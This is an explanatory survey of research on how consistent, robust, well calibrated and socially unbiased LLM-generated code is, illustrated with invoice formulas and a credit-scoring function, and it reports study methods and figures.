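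*Confident and Wrong* (2026) shows that how consistent a model appears depends on what researchers compare across runs. Claude varied least in the number of steps it took, but the patches it submitted for the same problem had an average similarity of 0.13. Gemini's step counts varied much more, yet its patches had a similarity of 0.42, partly because it repeated commands in loops. Neither similarity figure measures whether the patches worked.

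Variation is harder to notice in data analysis, where there is often no test and the code runs without error. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), six models wrote code for the same analysis many times at four temperatures. The code was almost always valid, but it produced different estimates from the same data. In one step, programs broke ties between records differently, which changed which records counted as first occurrences. The study suggests the instructions may not have been specific enough. The blank cell in the invoice sheet could have the same effect, since one formula might count that invoice and the next might leave it out.

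*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that an ambiguous request can affect consistency more than the choice of model. The agents in that study called software tools, such as a database search, and the details they supplied for each call were 28% less consistent when the task was ambiguous than when it was well structured. A user can reduce the ambiguity by stating how to treat blanks and ties, which is much easier than making a server add numbers in a fixed order.

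### Rewording the request

People rarely word a request exactly the same way twice, so robustness to rewording matters as much as consistency. *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) summarises an early study in which researchers paraphrased function descriptions without changing their meaning. GitHub Copilot's output changed in nearly half of the cases, and the change affected its correctness in 28%.

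*Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2026) proposes a way to find the smallest change in a request's wording that breaks the generated code. The method generates many variants of the request and tries them in order of their distance from the original, closest first, until one fails. Suppose the variants of the invoice request differ from the original by one, two, three and five words, and only the last one produces a wrong formula. The largest safe change is then three words and the smallest harmful one is five. The method reports both figures, each averaged over many tasks, because there may be no sensible variant with four changed words to test.

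The variants have to keep the original meaning. "Over 30 days late" is a fair paraphrase of "more than 30 days late", but "30 days or more late" is a different request, and a model would be right to change its formula in response. Paul and colleagues found that models were less robust on complex tasks and on advanced topics such as multi-threading, where a program does several things at once. They tested only models that are now obsolete, including Codex and Llama 2, so their method is more useful than their rankings.

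Several studies of rewording measure how much the code changes rather than whether it still works. *Code Roulette* (2025), for example, compares the structure of programs written from requests with typos, synonyms or paraphrases. It sent every request five times at temperature 0, and the output of two models, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3 Haiku, varied even when the wording stayed the same. If a program changes after one rewording, the wording may not be the cause, because repeating the original request might also have produced a different program.

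Rewording a request can also turn wrong code into right code. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) examines 52 cases where this happened with a small model. In five of them, a new description of the input led the model to rewrite the code that reads it, which removed a bug. In three others, the researchers could find no reason except chance. Counting only the answers that got worse will therefore exaggerate the harm from rewording.

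An agent's results can also depend on the wording of its other instructions. Jiang and colleagues tested two agents on just ten tasks. Both used the same Claude model and differed only in the name that their standing instructions gave them. One scored 0.988 and the other 0.793 on the chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. That gap is equivalent to about two tasks, so it justifies further tests but doesn't prove that names matter.

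The code that an agent has to repair can vary as well. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrote programs without changing what they do, for example by renaming variables, swapping the two branches of a condition or adding code that never runs. They ran each agent repeatedly on the original and rewritten versions of 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, to separate the effect of the rewriting from ordinary variation between runs.

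The agents' success rates fell by up to 6.7 percentage points, with statistically significant drops in six of 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. The agents also used up to 23% more tokens, measured by cost. These effects are modest, and most of them came from a few tasks. However, Mahmud and colleagues chose the changes at random, so someone who searched for the most confusing ones could produce larger effects. Some of the changes, such as an unused function named after a term in the bug report, are also unlike anything a coworker would write.

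No model was the most robust in every setting. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B was among the least affected models with one scaffold and the most affected with the other. This supports Pan and colleagues' argument that a claim of reliability is valid only for stated operating conditions, and that whatever is affected by a change of prompt, model or tool should be tested again.

### Easy questions, sixteen times over

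*Humanity's First Exam* is a Google benchmark that combines repetition and rewording. Its questions are elementary, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, explain how they chose them:

- They wrote 321 "seed" prompts. Each had to be simple and familiar, with a failure that would look absurd, and at least one of five models had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts.
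- They wrote four variants of each seed, changing details such as names or the order of clauses but keeping the logic. They kept a variant only if at least one of seven models had failed it. This left 315 families of five prompts.
- Four people attempted each seed. The researchers dropped 64 families because fewer than three people solved the seed.
- An audit for ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers and similar faults removed another 115 families. The researchers then cut one variant from each of the remaining 136, leaving 136 × 4 = 544 prompts.

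Eighteen models answered every prompt six times. The strictest score multiplies the pass^4 values of the four prompts in a family, which gives the chance that all 16 attempts, four per prompt, succeed. If a model gets three prompts right all six times and the fourth right five times, that one mistake in 24 answers lowers its score for the family from 1 to 0.33 (1 × 1 × 1 × 0.33).

| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at one prompt | All 16 attempts |
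|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The top five models reach 96% to 98% on one attempt but average 85.8% when all 16 attempts have to succeed. These figures do not measure how often models fail on everyday questions, because the researchers included only seeds and variants that some model had failed. However, 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, so most of the questions were not chosen for these models' own mistakes. People working without a calculator answered 90.8% of the final seeds correctly.

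Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail for lack of ability, since they solve almost every family at least once. That takes only one success in 16 attempts at four different questions. When given the same prompt repeatedly, however, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly always gave the same verdict, and the prompts it failed were mostly ones it kept failing. Its chance of at least one success in four attempts at a prompt was 97.9%, barely above its 97.5% chance of four successes. Across all 18 models, the researchers estimate that about half of the shortfall comes from prompts that a model got wrong on all six attempts and half from results that varied.

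The benchmark has no coding tasks, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Its mathematical and rule-following questions are closer to technical work, and three models answered at least 97.5% of them correctly on all 16 attempts. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning setting from low to high increased its score on these questions from 55.1% to 97.5%, but increased its score on visual questions by only three points.

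### Two years of agents

The Princeton study tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where its provider allowed that setting. The models also received five paraphrases of each request. In separate runs, the researchers gave tools a 20% chance of failing, or changed details such as field names and date formats.

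Robustness here is the accuracy after a change divided by the original accuracy, capped at 1. If a model solves 60% of tasks in the original wording and 54% when they are paraphrased, its score is 0.9. Because the ratio compares only overall accuracy, it can miss changes on individual tasks. If a model solved tasks 1 to 5 out of ten in the original wording and tasks 6 to 10 in the new one, it would score 1 even though the rewording had changed every result.

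Reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases on the study's overall score, which also counts how well agents predicted their own success. Outcome consistency remained low for all the models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Some agents were more consistent on hard questions than on easy ones, probably because they failed the hard ones every time.

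Most models performed almost as well with failed tools and altered formats as under normal conditions, although the researchers tried only a limited range of faults. Rewording the requests caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where several models lost much of their accuracy. Most leading models handled paraphrases well on the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead to a completely different web search.

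The study has clear limits as evidence about code. Neither benchmark consists of programming tasks, 26 airline tasks is a small sample, and each benchmark used a single scaffold. Using only five attempts per task also inflates outcome consistency. A model with an exact 50% chance of success on every task should score 0 but would average 0.2, because the success rate over so few attempts rarely matches the true rate. Temperature 0 may make agents look more consistent than they are at the settings people use. Developers have since released several newer generations of models. An earlier version of the paper miscalculated outcome consistency, so figures quoted from it may be wrong.

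### Would a good enough model be consistent anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that improving accuracy does not remove the need to test reliability separately. It would do so only at the limit, where a model is always right and therefore perfectly consistent. Current models are far from perfect on realistic agent tasks, and researchers keep building harder benchmarks. Two models with equal accuracy can also differ in how they fail, since one may fail on a fixed set of tasks that its users can avoid while the other fails unpredictably.

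Measuring consistency separately from accuracy is most useful when accuracy is moderate. If a model's accuracy is *a*, its outcome consistency must lie between (2*a* − 1)² and 1. At 60% accuracy, consistency can be anywhere from 0.04 to 1, so the accuracy score gives almost no information about it. At 98% accuracy, it must be at least 0.92. A separate measure therefore adds less as models improve on a given kind of task, and harder benchmarks don't change that for a firm that only needs its invoices added up. But even a model that is right 98% of the time has about a one in three chance of making at least one mistake in 20 independent requests.

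## Does stated confidence show which outputs to check?

If one of 20 generated formulas is probably wrong, the user can check all 20 or look for a sign of which ones need checking. That sign could be a confidence score, which estimates the probability that an output is correct, usually as a number from 0 to 1. Thorne suggested asking for a score in the prompt and expected it to be "an invaluable indicator" of quality problems. Researchers have tested this approach and three others, mostly on program code rather than spreadsheet formulas.

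### Where a score can come from

The cheapest source is the model's own token probabilities, since the software computes them anyway. Suppose the faulty invoice formula has 20 tokens, and the model gave 19 of them a probability of 0.99 but gave `>=` only 0.55. Researchers combine such figures in several ways:

| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.99¹⁹ × 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Average | (19 × 0.99 + 0.55) / 20 | 0.97 |
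| Minimum | Lowest of the 20 | 0.55 |

The average probability barely reflects the doubtful symbol. The product shrinks as outputs get longer, so a long correct formula can score below a short wrong one. The minimum identifies the doubtful symbol, but a low probability doesn't always mean there is a mistake. If SUMIFS and SUMPRODUCT are both good ways to begin the formula, the model may give each a probability of about one half.

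A user can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct. In a variant, researchers ask the model whether the code is correct and use the probability it assigns to the token "True" as the score.

Another approach is to make the same request several times and compare the answers. Someone who gets five invoice formulas can run them all on the same sheet and compare the totals, so that differently written formulas still count as agreeing if they give the same result. If some return 600 and others 800, that is a good reason to look closer. Disagreement can also expose a gap in the request, such as the missing instruction about blank cells. But this check misses an error that appears in every answer, such as a mistaken `>=`.

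Finally, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether an output is correct. These activations are the long lists of numbers, one for each token, that the model computes as it processes text. The probe learns from outputs already known to be right or wrong.

In a chat window, a user can ask the model to state its confidence as a number or can repeat the request, though repeating it takes time and costs money. Token probabilities are available for open models and through some programming interfaces, but other providers hide them. Probes need labelled examples and access to the model's activations, so they are realistic for a company that builds coding tools but not for someone working on a spreadsheet.

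### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores can be useful in two ways. They can be calibrated, meaning that outputs with a score of 0.9 are correct 90% of the time, and they can discriminate, meaning that correct outputs get higher scores than incorrect ones. Suppose a model writes ten formulas, five with a confidence of 0.9 and five with a confidence of 0.6, and three in each group are right. The 0.9 scores are too high, and the scores don't help a reader choose which formulas to check, because both groups are right 60% of the time.

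Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. Researchers put outputs with similar confidence into groups, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the outputs:

ECE = Σ (group size / total) × |accuracy − average confidence|

ECE = 5/10 × |0.6 − 0.9| + 5/10 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.15

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower is better, and both calibration and discrimination affect it:

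Brier = (3 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9² + 3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.285

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. Six correct and four incorrect formulas make 24 pairs. The correct formula has the higher score in six pairs and the lower score in six, and the remaining 12 are ties:

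AUROC = (6 + 12/2) / 24 = 0.5

A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The treatment of ties matters when models give round figures such as 0.9. The formula printed in Rabanser and colleagues' agent study gives ties no credit, which would reduce the result here to 0.25.

If all ten formulas had a confidence of 0.6, the calibration error would be zero, but the user would still have no idea which ones to check. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, warn that ECE is misleadingly low for any score that always equals the overall share of correct outputs, known as the base rate. They therefore also report a skill score, which compares the Brier score with the one that the base rate *p* would earn:

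skill = (reference − Brier) / reference, where reference = *p* × (1 − *p*)

A perfect score has a skill of 1, and always giving the base rate has a skill of 0. Germany's weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast. The table compares the two cases above with a more useful set of scores:

| Confidence of the ten formulas | ECE | Brier | Skill | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five (3 right), 0.6 for five (3 right) | 0.15 | 0.285 | −0.19 | 0.50 |
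| 0.6 for all ten (6 right) | 0 | 0.240 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 for five (5 right), 0.2 for five (1 right) | 0.05 | 0.085 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

In the last case, a user who checked only the five formulas with low scores would find all four errors. The scores in the middle row are better calibrated but would not help at all.

### Token probabilities are a poor guide

Spiess and colleagues evaluated models that are now several generations old, including GPT-3.5 and Codex, on completing lines of code, writing functions and repairing faulty programs. Calibration error ranged from 0.09 to 0.73. Of the completed lines with an average token probability above 90%, only 52% passed the tests. Codex's probabilities did match how often its next token was the one in the original code, which it was trained to predict, but code it rated as likely often failed the tests.

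Even an accurate score for a whole program is of limited use, because the user still has to find the fault. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) tested scores for individual lines and tokens. GPT-4o and a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, wrote functions for problems from four benchmarks. When a function failed its tests, stronger models looked for the smallest change that would make it pass, and the researchers labelled the changed parts as wrong. In one of GPT-4o's functions, the only token that needed changing was `>=`.

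Raw scores are often too high, so researchers commonly correct them with Platt scaling. This fits an S-shaped curve that converts raw scores into observed rates of correctness, using a sample of outputs with known results. The results for GPT-4o's lines were:

| Source of the score | AUROC | Skill before scaling | Skill after scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.61 | −0.34 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
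| Agreement among samples | 0.72 | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Asking the model | 0.75 | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Probe on a 0.5-billion-parameter model | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Probe on a 7-billion-parameter model | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

Token probabilities had the lowest calibration error after scaling, and asking the model gave the highest, but the scaled probabilities only did so well because nearly all of them were close to the base rate, as in the case where every formula gets 0.6. The probes did best overall. They used activations from small Qwen models that processed GPT-4o's code, so they didn't need GPT-4o's own activations.

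Of the two methods open to an ordinary user, asking GPT-4o for its confidence worked better on short puzzles, and checking agreement among samples worked better on functions from real GitHub projects. On the puzzles, which came from HumanEval+, asking gave an AUROC of 0.94 and agreement gave 0.59. On the GitHub functions, asking gave 0.63 and agreement gave 0.75. The 0.94 may be partly luck, because it is based on only 24 faulty functions. The 0.63 is discouraging for anyone who relies on the model's own estimate, since GPT-4o solved only 24% of the GitHub problems and its users had the most to check there.

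The labels are approximate, because the smallest change the researchers found may not be the smallest possible, and a fault can often be repaired in more than one place. Gros and Devanbu also acknowledge that they had no untouched test set, which may make the probes look better than they are. Both models were less capable than the best available even in 2025.

### The least certain token

When a model revises existing code, it copies most of the text unchanged, with high probability, and the few tokens it changes determine whether the revision is right. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore expected that averaging probabilities over the whole output would hide low probabilities on the changed tokens. They tested 14 open models on 777 bugs, 1,041 security flaws and 900 comments from code reviewers.

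For bug repair, scaling made the average token probability nearly the same for every fix from five of the 14 models. The minimum token probability varied much more, with scaled scores in five to nine of the ten confidence ranges and calibration errors of 0.04 to 0.08. It also ranked correct fixes above incorrect ones better than the averages did.

The minimum's advantage did not extend to review comments, where averages ranked revisions slightly better. Lin and colleagues explain that a reviewer's comment often allows several good edits, so a low probability may reflect a choice between them, as with SUMIFS and SUMPRODUCT. Calibration errors on this task mostly stayed above 0.14 with a single correction curve. Fitting separate curves to groups of similar revisions usually reduced the error, and for CodeLlama-70B it cut the minimum's error from 0.21 to 0.10.

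None of these tests involved running the code. Lin and colleagues counted a revision as correct if it matched the developer's own fix or, under a looser rule, if it moved the text even slightly closer to that fix. For security flaws, they also used a tool that scans code for known problems, and even the minimum token confidence had little or no relation to success on that measure. The results support highlighting a model's least certain token in a coding tool, but they are better evidence of whether a revision resembles a human's fix than of whether it works.

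### Is it working, and is it safe?

Models can be more overconfident about one property of their code than about another. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, had three models write 36,000 programs for 100 Python tasks, each designed to elicit a particular security flaw. In separate follow-up requests, they asked the models how likely each program was to work and how likely it was to be secure.

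The figures for whether the code worked were almost useless. Adding each model's average overconfidence to its success rate gives its average stated confidence:

| Model | Programs that worked | Average stated confidence that they worked |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54% | about 97% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | about 92% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 14% | about 91% |

A user who saw only the stated confidence figures could hardly have distinguished a model that was right half the time from one that was right one time in seven.

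Calibration was better for security than for function. The paper gives two sets of calibration errors for security, roughly 0.46, 0.25 and 0.41 for GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and Qwen in one place and 0.41, 0.16 and 0.24 in another. Both sets are below the errors for function, which were about 0.57, 0.43 and 0.77. Siddiq and colleagues suggest that many security flaws are visible in the code itself, whereas a program may fail because of a missing import or some other condition that the model can't see. But they report no AUROC, so the models may have given lower confidence for security overall without being any better at picking out the insecure programs.

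The security request told the model to assume that the program passed its functional tests, but the researchers counted every program that failed those tests as insecure. When they kept only the programs that passed, the calibration error fell by 31% to 39%, so some of the apparent overconfidence about security came from the scoring.

When GPT-4o-mini was asked to list possible weaknesses before stating its confidence, its figures became more realistic on average but were still less informative than the base rate. At a temperature of 0.6, its calibration error with this method was 0.12, compared with 0.55 at temperature 0. Its Brier score was 0.15. Since 14% of its programs were secure, giving a figure of 14% for every program would have produced a better (lower) score of 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.12.

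One method in the study had a calibration error of almost zero. It gave all 20 sampled programs the same confidence score, which was the share of them that passed the tests. A user who had those tests could run them on each program and would not need the score.

Results were much worse when the models had to fix security flaws in real projects. Across 125 such tasks, calibration errors rose to 0.70 to 0.73, and 70% to 83% of all patches were insecure yet had a stated confidence of at least 0.8. Part of the rise came from patches that would not build, which counted as insecure, but the error was still about 0.5 among patches that did build. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash are small, old models, so current ones may do better.

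### Better calibration without better sorting

Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) argue in *Beyond Confidence* that lowering calibration error, which many papers treat as progress in itself, may not change which outputs a user should accept. Most corrections, including Platt scaling, change the scores but keep their order, so a user who has time to check the ten lowest-scoring formulas will check the same ten with or without the correction.

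They tested this with seven models that classify code as defective or vulnerable, using 13 uncertainty measures and three correction methods. To test how useful each measure was, they discarded the least certain predictions step by step and recorded the accuracy of the rest. The area under the resulting curve is larger when errors are discarded early.

For the model CodeBERT, correcting one score for vulnerability detection reduced its calibration error from 12.9% to 2.2%, but the area under the curve stayed at about 0.754. On defect prediction, correcting another score reduced its calibration error from 72.13% to 0.10%. That type of score still had an area of only 0.772 to 0.843 across the models, while better ones reached 0.915 to 0.928. No single measure worked best for every model and task.

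These models label existing code rather than write it, so the numbers may not apply to generated formulas. The argument about order still applies, because it holds mathematically for any score. Someone who only wants to know which outputs to check first needs discrimination, meaning scores that tend to be lower for wrong outputs than for right ones. Calibration still matters to a firm that wants a fixed rule, such as accepting every output with a score above 0.95, since that rule is safe only if such outputs are right about 95% of the time.

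Rabanser and colleagues found the same split between calibration and discrimination in general-purpose agents, which they asked to rate their confidence after finishing each task. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench's airline tasks, but not on GAIA's more open-ended questions, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

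Higher accuracy alone could explain part of the better calibration. If an agent always reports 90% confidence and its accuracy rises from 60% to 85%, its calibration error falls from 0.30 to 0.05, but its AUROC stays at 0.5. Faulty benchmarks can also distort the results. Calibration improved markedly when the researchers removed the τ-bench tasks with known errors, because an agent that solves a task but is marked wrong by a faulty answer key looks overconfident. Coding benchmarks whose tests reject correct code would have the same effect.

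### Can a prompt supply the figure?

Thorne proposes asking the model for a confidence figure, which would be generated text, not a token probability. This favours the proposal, because in Gros and Devanbu's tests, GPT-4o's stated confidence separated good lines from bad ones better than its token probabilities did.

A reply of 95% still does not mean the output has a 95% chance of being right. Every study here that asked models for a figure found that the raw figures were too high on at least some tasks, and the gap between stated confidence and accuracy was largest on realistic code. Correcting the figures requires past outputs with known results, which few spreadsheet users have. These studies also asked for the figure after the model had finished its answer, whereas Thorne suggests asking for it in the original prompt. None of them tested spreadsheet formulas.

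A model's stated confidence could still help a user decide what to check first. If 10 of 100 formulas are wrong and there is time to check 20, a random selection would find two of the errors on average. Checking the 20 formulas with the lowest confidence would find about five if the confidence figures had an AUROC of 0.75, the value for GPT-4o's lines overall, and about three at 0.63, the value for real projects. Both estimates assume that the scores of right and wrong formulas follow bell curves of equal width. The remaining errors would be among the 80 formulas with higher confidence, which would look safe to the user.

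## How is bias in generated code measured?

Tests, repeated runs and confidence scores all concern whether code does what someone asked for. Code can do that and still be biased. Suppose the firm with the overdue invoices asks a model for a function that decides which customers may buy on credit, and its customer records include each person's sex:

```python
def offer_credit(customer):
    score = 0
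    if customer["on_time_payments"] >= 10:
        score += 2
    if customer["years"] > 2:
        score += 1
    if customer["sex"] == "male":
        score += 1
    return score >= 3
```

The last rule shows social bias because it treats people differently based on a protected attribute (a characteristic, such as sex or race, that should not affect the decision). If the model had written `> 10` instead of `>= 10`, that would be an error but not social bias, because men and women with ten payments would lose the same two points. Preference bias concerns the tools and services the model chooses. A model that uses Google's cloud service for every program that needs one, whatever the firm already uses, has a preference even if the program treats all customers alike.

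Ordinary tests miss both kinds of bias. A programmer might test the function on a reliable customer of five years and on an unreliable one, and get the right answer for both, whatever their sex. A program that uses Google's service also passes its tests as long as the service works. Nobody can identify a preference for one provider from a single program, because the program has to use some provider.

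### Switching one attribute

The standard test for social bias runs the function twice on the same person and changes only the protected attribute. Nobody has to know the right answer, because the two results only have to match:

f(other details, sex = female) = f(other details, sex = male)

| Customer | On-time payments | Years as customer | Result as a woman | Result as a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
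| A | 12 | 5 | Credit | Credit |
| B | 12 | 1 | No credit | Credit |
| C | 3 | 5 | No credit | No credit |

Only customer B exposes the bias, because the extra point doesn't change the result for A, who qualifies without it, or for C, who falls short even with it. As with the invoice that was exactly 30 days late, the test works only if it includes a borderline case.

To measure a model instead of a single function, researchers ask it for many functions and count the biased ones. If switching only sex changes the result of 30 functions out of 200, the bias score is:

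30 / 200 = 15%

With 200 functions, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. The score counts functions rather than the people they affect, so a function that refuses every woman counts the same as one that refuses only women who are new customers.

### Where the bias score came from

*Uncovering and Quantifying Social Biases in Code Generation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the score, but without the paired test. The researchers showed models two harmless functions, one that finds bad cars and one that finds delicious apples, followed by the first line of a third, such as `find_disgusting_people(people, ethnicity)`. The model InCoder completed this example by selecting Hispanic people. The researchers collected ten completions for each of 392 such prompts and trained a classifier on human judgements to flag the biased ones. Scores ranged from 9.36% for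 the smallest CodeGen model to 82.64% for OpenAI's Codex.

These prompts invite the bias, because it is hard to complete a function with that name and that input without singling out an ethnic group. Codex's score was about the same for compliments such as "stylish" (82.38%) as for one set of insults (80.22%), so the bias did not depend on the word being an insult. Codex was also the best at programming of the models tested, and its high score may partly reflect skill at continuing a pattern. The results show that the models would write such code when led to it, but not how often they would do so when given an ordinary request.

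In *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used more realistic requests and the paired test. Their 334 prompts asked for functions about income, employment and health insurance, such as one that assesses whether a person is employable. Each prompt listed the columns of a real dataset and told the model it could use any of them. A function counted as biased if changing only a protected attribute ever changed its result. Of GPT-4's functions, 38.9% were biased by gender, 39.5% by age and 3.0% by race.

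Huang and colleagues also repeated each request five times. GPT-4-turbo's functions showed age bias in 52.1% of single attempts. At least one of the five functions was biased for 84.1% of the prompts, but all five were biased for only 18.3%, so most prompts produced both biased and unbiased functions.

The researchers checked the test by labelling the functions from one of Google's models by hand. The test had found 141 of the 153 biased cases and raised no false alarms. It missed some functions with a cut-off at age 65 because none of the test values was above 65. Adding more values caught every case but increased the testing time from 57 seconds to more than an hour.

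### Newer benchmarks

*Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (Rabbi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) measures bias with 343 coding tasks written in deliberately neutral language. In one, the model has to complete a function, `suitable_for_journalist`, for a person described by degree subject, communication skill, gender and religion. One biased answer required a journalism degree and excluded transgender people. The share of each model's functions that were biased on at least one of seven protected attributes ranged from 28.3% for CodeLlama to 60.6% for GPT-3.5.

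The four models differed in which groups they favoured. When race affected the result, GPT-3.5 tended to favour Black people and Google's codechat-bison white people. Lowering the temperature setting from 1.0 to 0.2 raised CodeLlama's bias score from 28.5% to 65.2% but cut codechat-bison's from 40.1% to 19.4%. A bias score therefore applies only to a particular model at a particular setting.

*FairCoder* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, on hiring, college admissions and medical priority. It found less bias by gender and race than by age, income and parents' education. Most models favoured college applicants whose parents had a high income or a PhD, which a test covering only gender and race would have missed.

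Du and colleagues combined two quantities into a single score. *R* is the share of answers that leave out the protected attributes, and *E* measures how evenly the remaining answers favour the different groups:

FairScore = *R* + *E* − *R* × *E*

If *R* is 0.5 and *E* is 0.6, the score is 0.8. The score is a perfect 1 whenever *E* is 1, so a model could get it if half of its functions favoured men and the other half favoured women, even though every function would fail the paired test.

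The same researchers asked models to write test cases, which were more biased than the functions. When asked for a person at high risk of HIV, models often described a Black man. A team that uses models to write both its code and its tests may therefore find similar assumptions in each.

Much decision software learns from past records, using columns the programmer chooses, and has no visible rule about sex or race. In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, to write both programs with explicit rules and programs that learn from data. Protected attributes appeared in about 59% of the first kind and about 88% of the second. The models were able to leave out useless columns. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, used 89.1% of the protected attributes but only 11.0% of irrelevant ones such as favourite colour.

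These figures measure which columns the code uses, not whether anyone's result changes. The paired test would have required training every program, and a trained program may give sex almost no weight. Bui and colleagues therefore describe their figure as a measure of risk. The difference between 59% and 88% is still informative because they counted both kinds of program in the same way.

GPT-5 Mini, from 2025, is the newest model that wrote code in any of these studies, so the scores are a poor guide to how often the leading models of late 2026 write biased code. The same tests would work on those models unchanged.

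### Attributes that should matter

The paired test shows only whether an attribute affects the result, so somebody has to decide which attributes should not matter before the test can measure bias. In *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, Chen, Tang and Storer (2026) had GPT-4o write functions to assess credit risk, then changed the value of each attribute in turn. When GPT-4o could choose which attributes to use, the results of 90% of its functions depended on the amount of credit requested. This is not a sign of unfairness, because a lender needs to know the size of the loan.

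Researchers differ on which attributes a function can use without being counted as biased. Huang and colleagues treated education as protected, so they counted a hiring function as biased if it preferred the better-qualified applicant. By this definition, 30.5% of GPT-4's functions were biased on education, which contributed to its overall bias score of 59.9%. Rabbi and colleagues list age as a protected attribute, but also as a relevant factor in tasks about licences. A function that issued driving licences without considering age would be wrong.

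In another task, Chen and colleagues asked for functions that estimate whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Switching the person's sex affected 78% of the functions, and switching race affected none. Because men and women earn different amounts on average, using sex may make the estimate more accurate. Whether using sex is harmful depends on how the estimate is used, such as to set a loan limit or to study the pay gap.

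GPT-4o wrote credit functions that were biased by sex 62% of the time when the prompt told it to use every attribute in the list, but only 21% of the time when it could choose which to use. About two thirds of the original 62% therefore came from the instruction to use every attribute, including sex. The lower figure is a better measure of what the model does by itself, but the higher one is relevant to anyone who pastes in all their column headings and asks for a formula that uses them.

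Chen and colleagues also called a function biased only if more than 10% of the people in the dataset got a different result, because they did not want to penalise isolated cases. If 8% of the firm's customers were like customer B, `offer_credit` would be biased by Huang and colleagues' definition but not by Chen and colleagues'. Two bias scores are comparable only if the researchers used the same attributes, the same threshold and similar prompts.

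### Proxies

A function can also discriminate without using a protected attribute. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose system learns that people in a certain postcode often fail to repay loans. If most residents share an ethnic background, the postcode acts as a proxy for ethnicity, and refusing loans by postcode harms that group even though the system has no data on ethnicity.

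The paired test misses proxies because it holds everything else constant. If the firm's function deducted a point for that postcode, changing a customer's race but not their address would not affect the result. Removing every proxy is rarely practical, since many also contain information that a lender has good reason to use. Bui and colleagues left proxies to future research, so their figures don't cover this form of discrimination.

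Looking for proxies requires comparing results across real groups of people. If one group is approved less often, the comparison alone can't show whether the cause is a proxy or a real difference in payment records.

### Does it help to ask for fair code?

Asking a model for fair code has mixed results. Huang and colleagues told GPT-4 to avoid bias and listed the protected attributes, which reduced its overall score from 59.9% to 36.2%. Adding two examples of unbiased code raised it to 68.6%, perhaps because the longer prompt mentioned the protected attributes more often. Rabbi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to think step by step and consider fairness, and its score rose from 60.6% to 72.7%. Claude 3 Haiku's score rose from 36.3% to 48.8% when the prompt also described it as a fair and impartial developer.

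Specific feedback worked much better. When Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the results of the paired tests and asked it to correct the bias, its score fell to 10.5%, and to 4.8% when they also told it to identify and avoid attributes that might cause bias. Models seem to need this feedback because they fail to detect bias in their own code. GPT-3.5 detected only 18.8% of the age-biased functions it had written.

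The improvement may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the same kind of test for the feedback and the final score. Any bias the tests missed would have gone undetected in both. The researchers also compared ten repaired functions with the originals by hand and found that three no longer did the same job.

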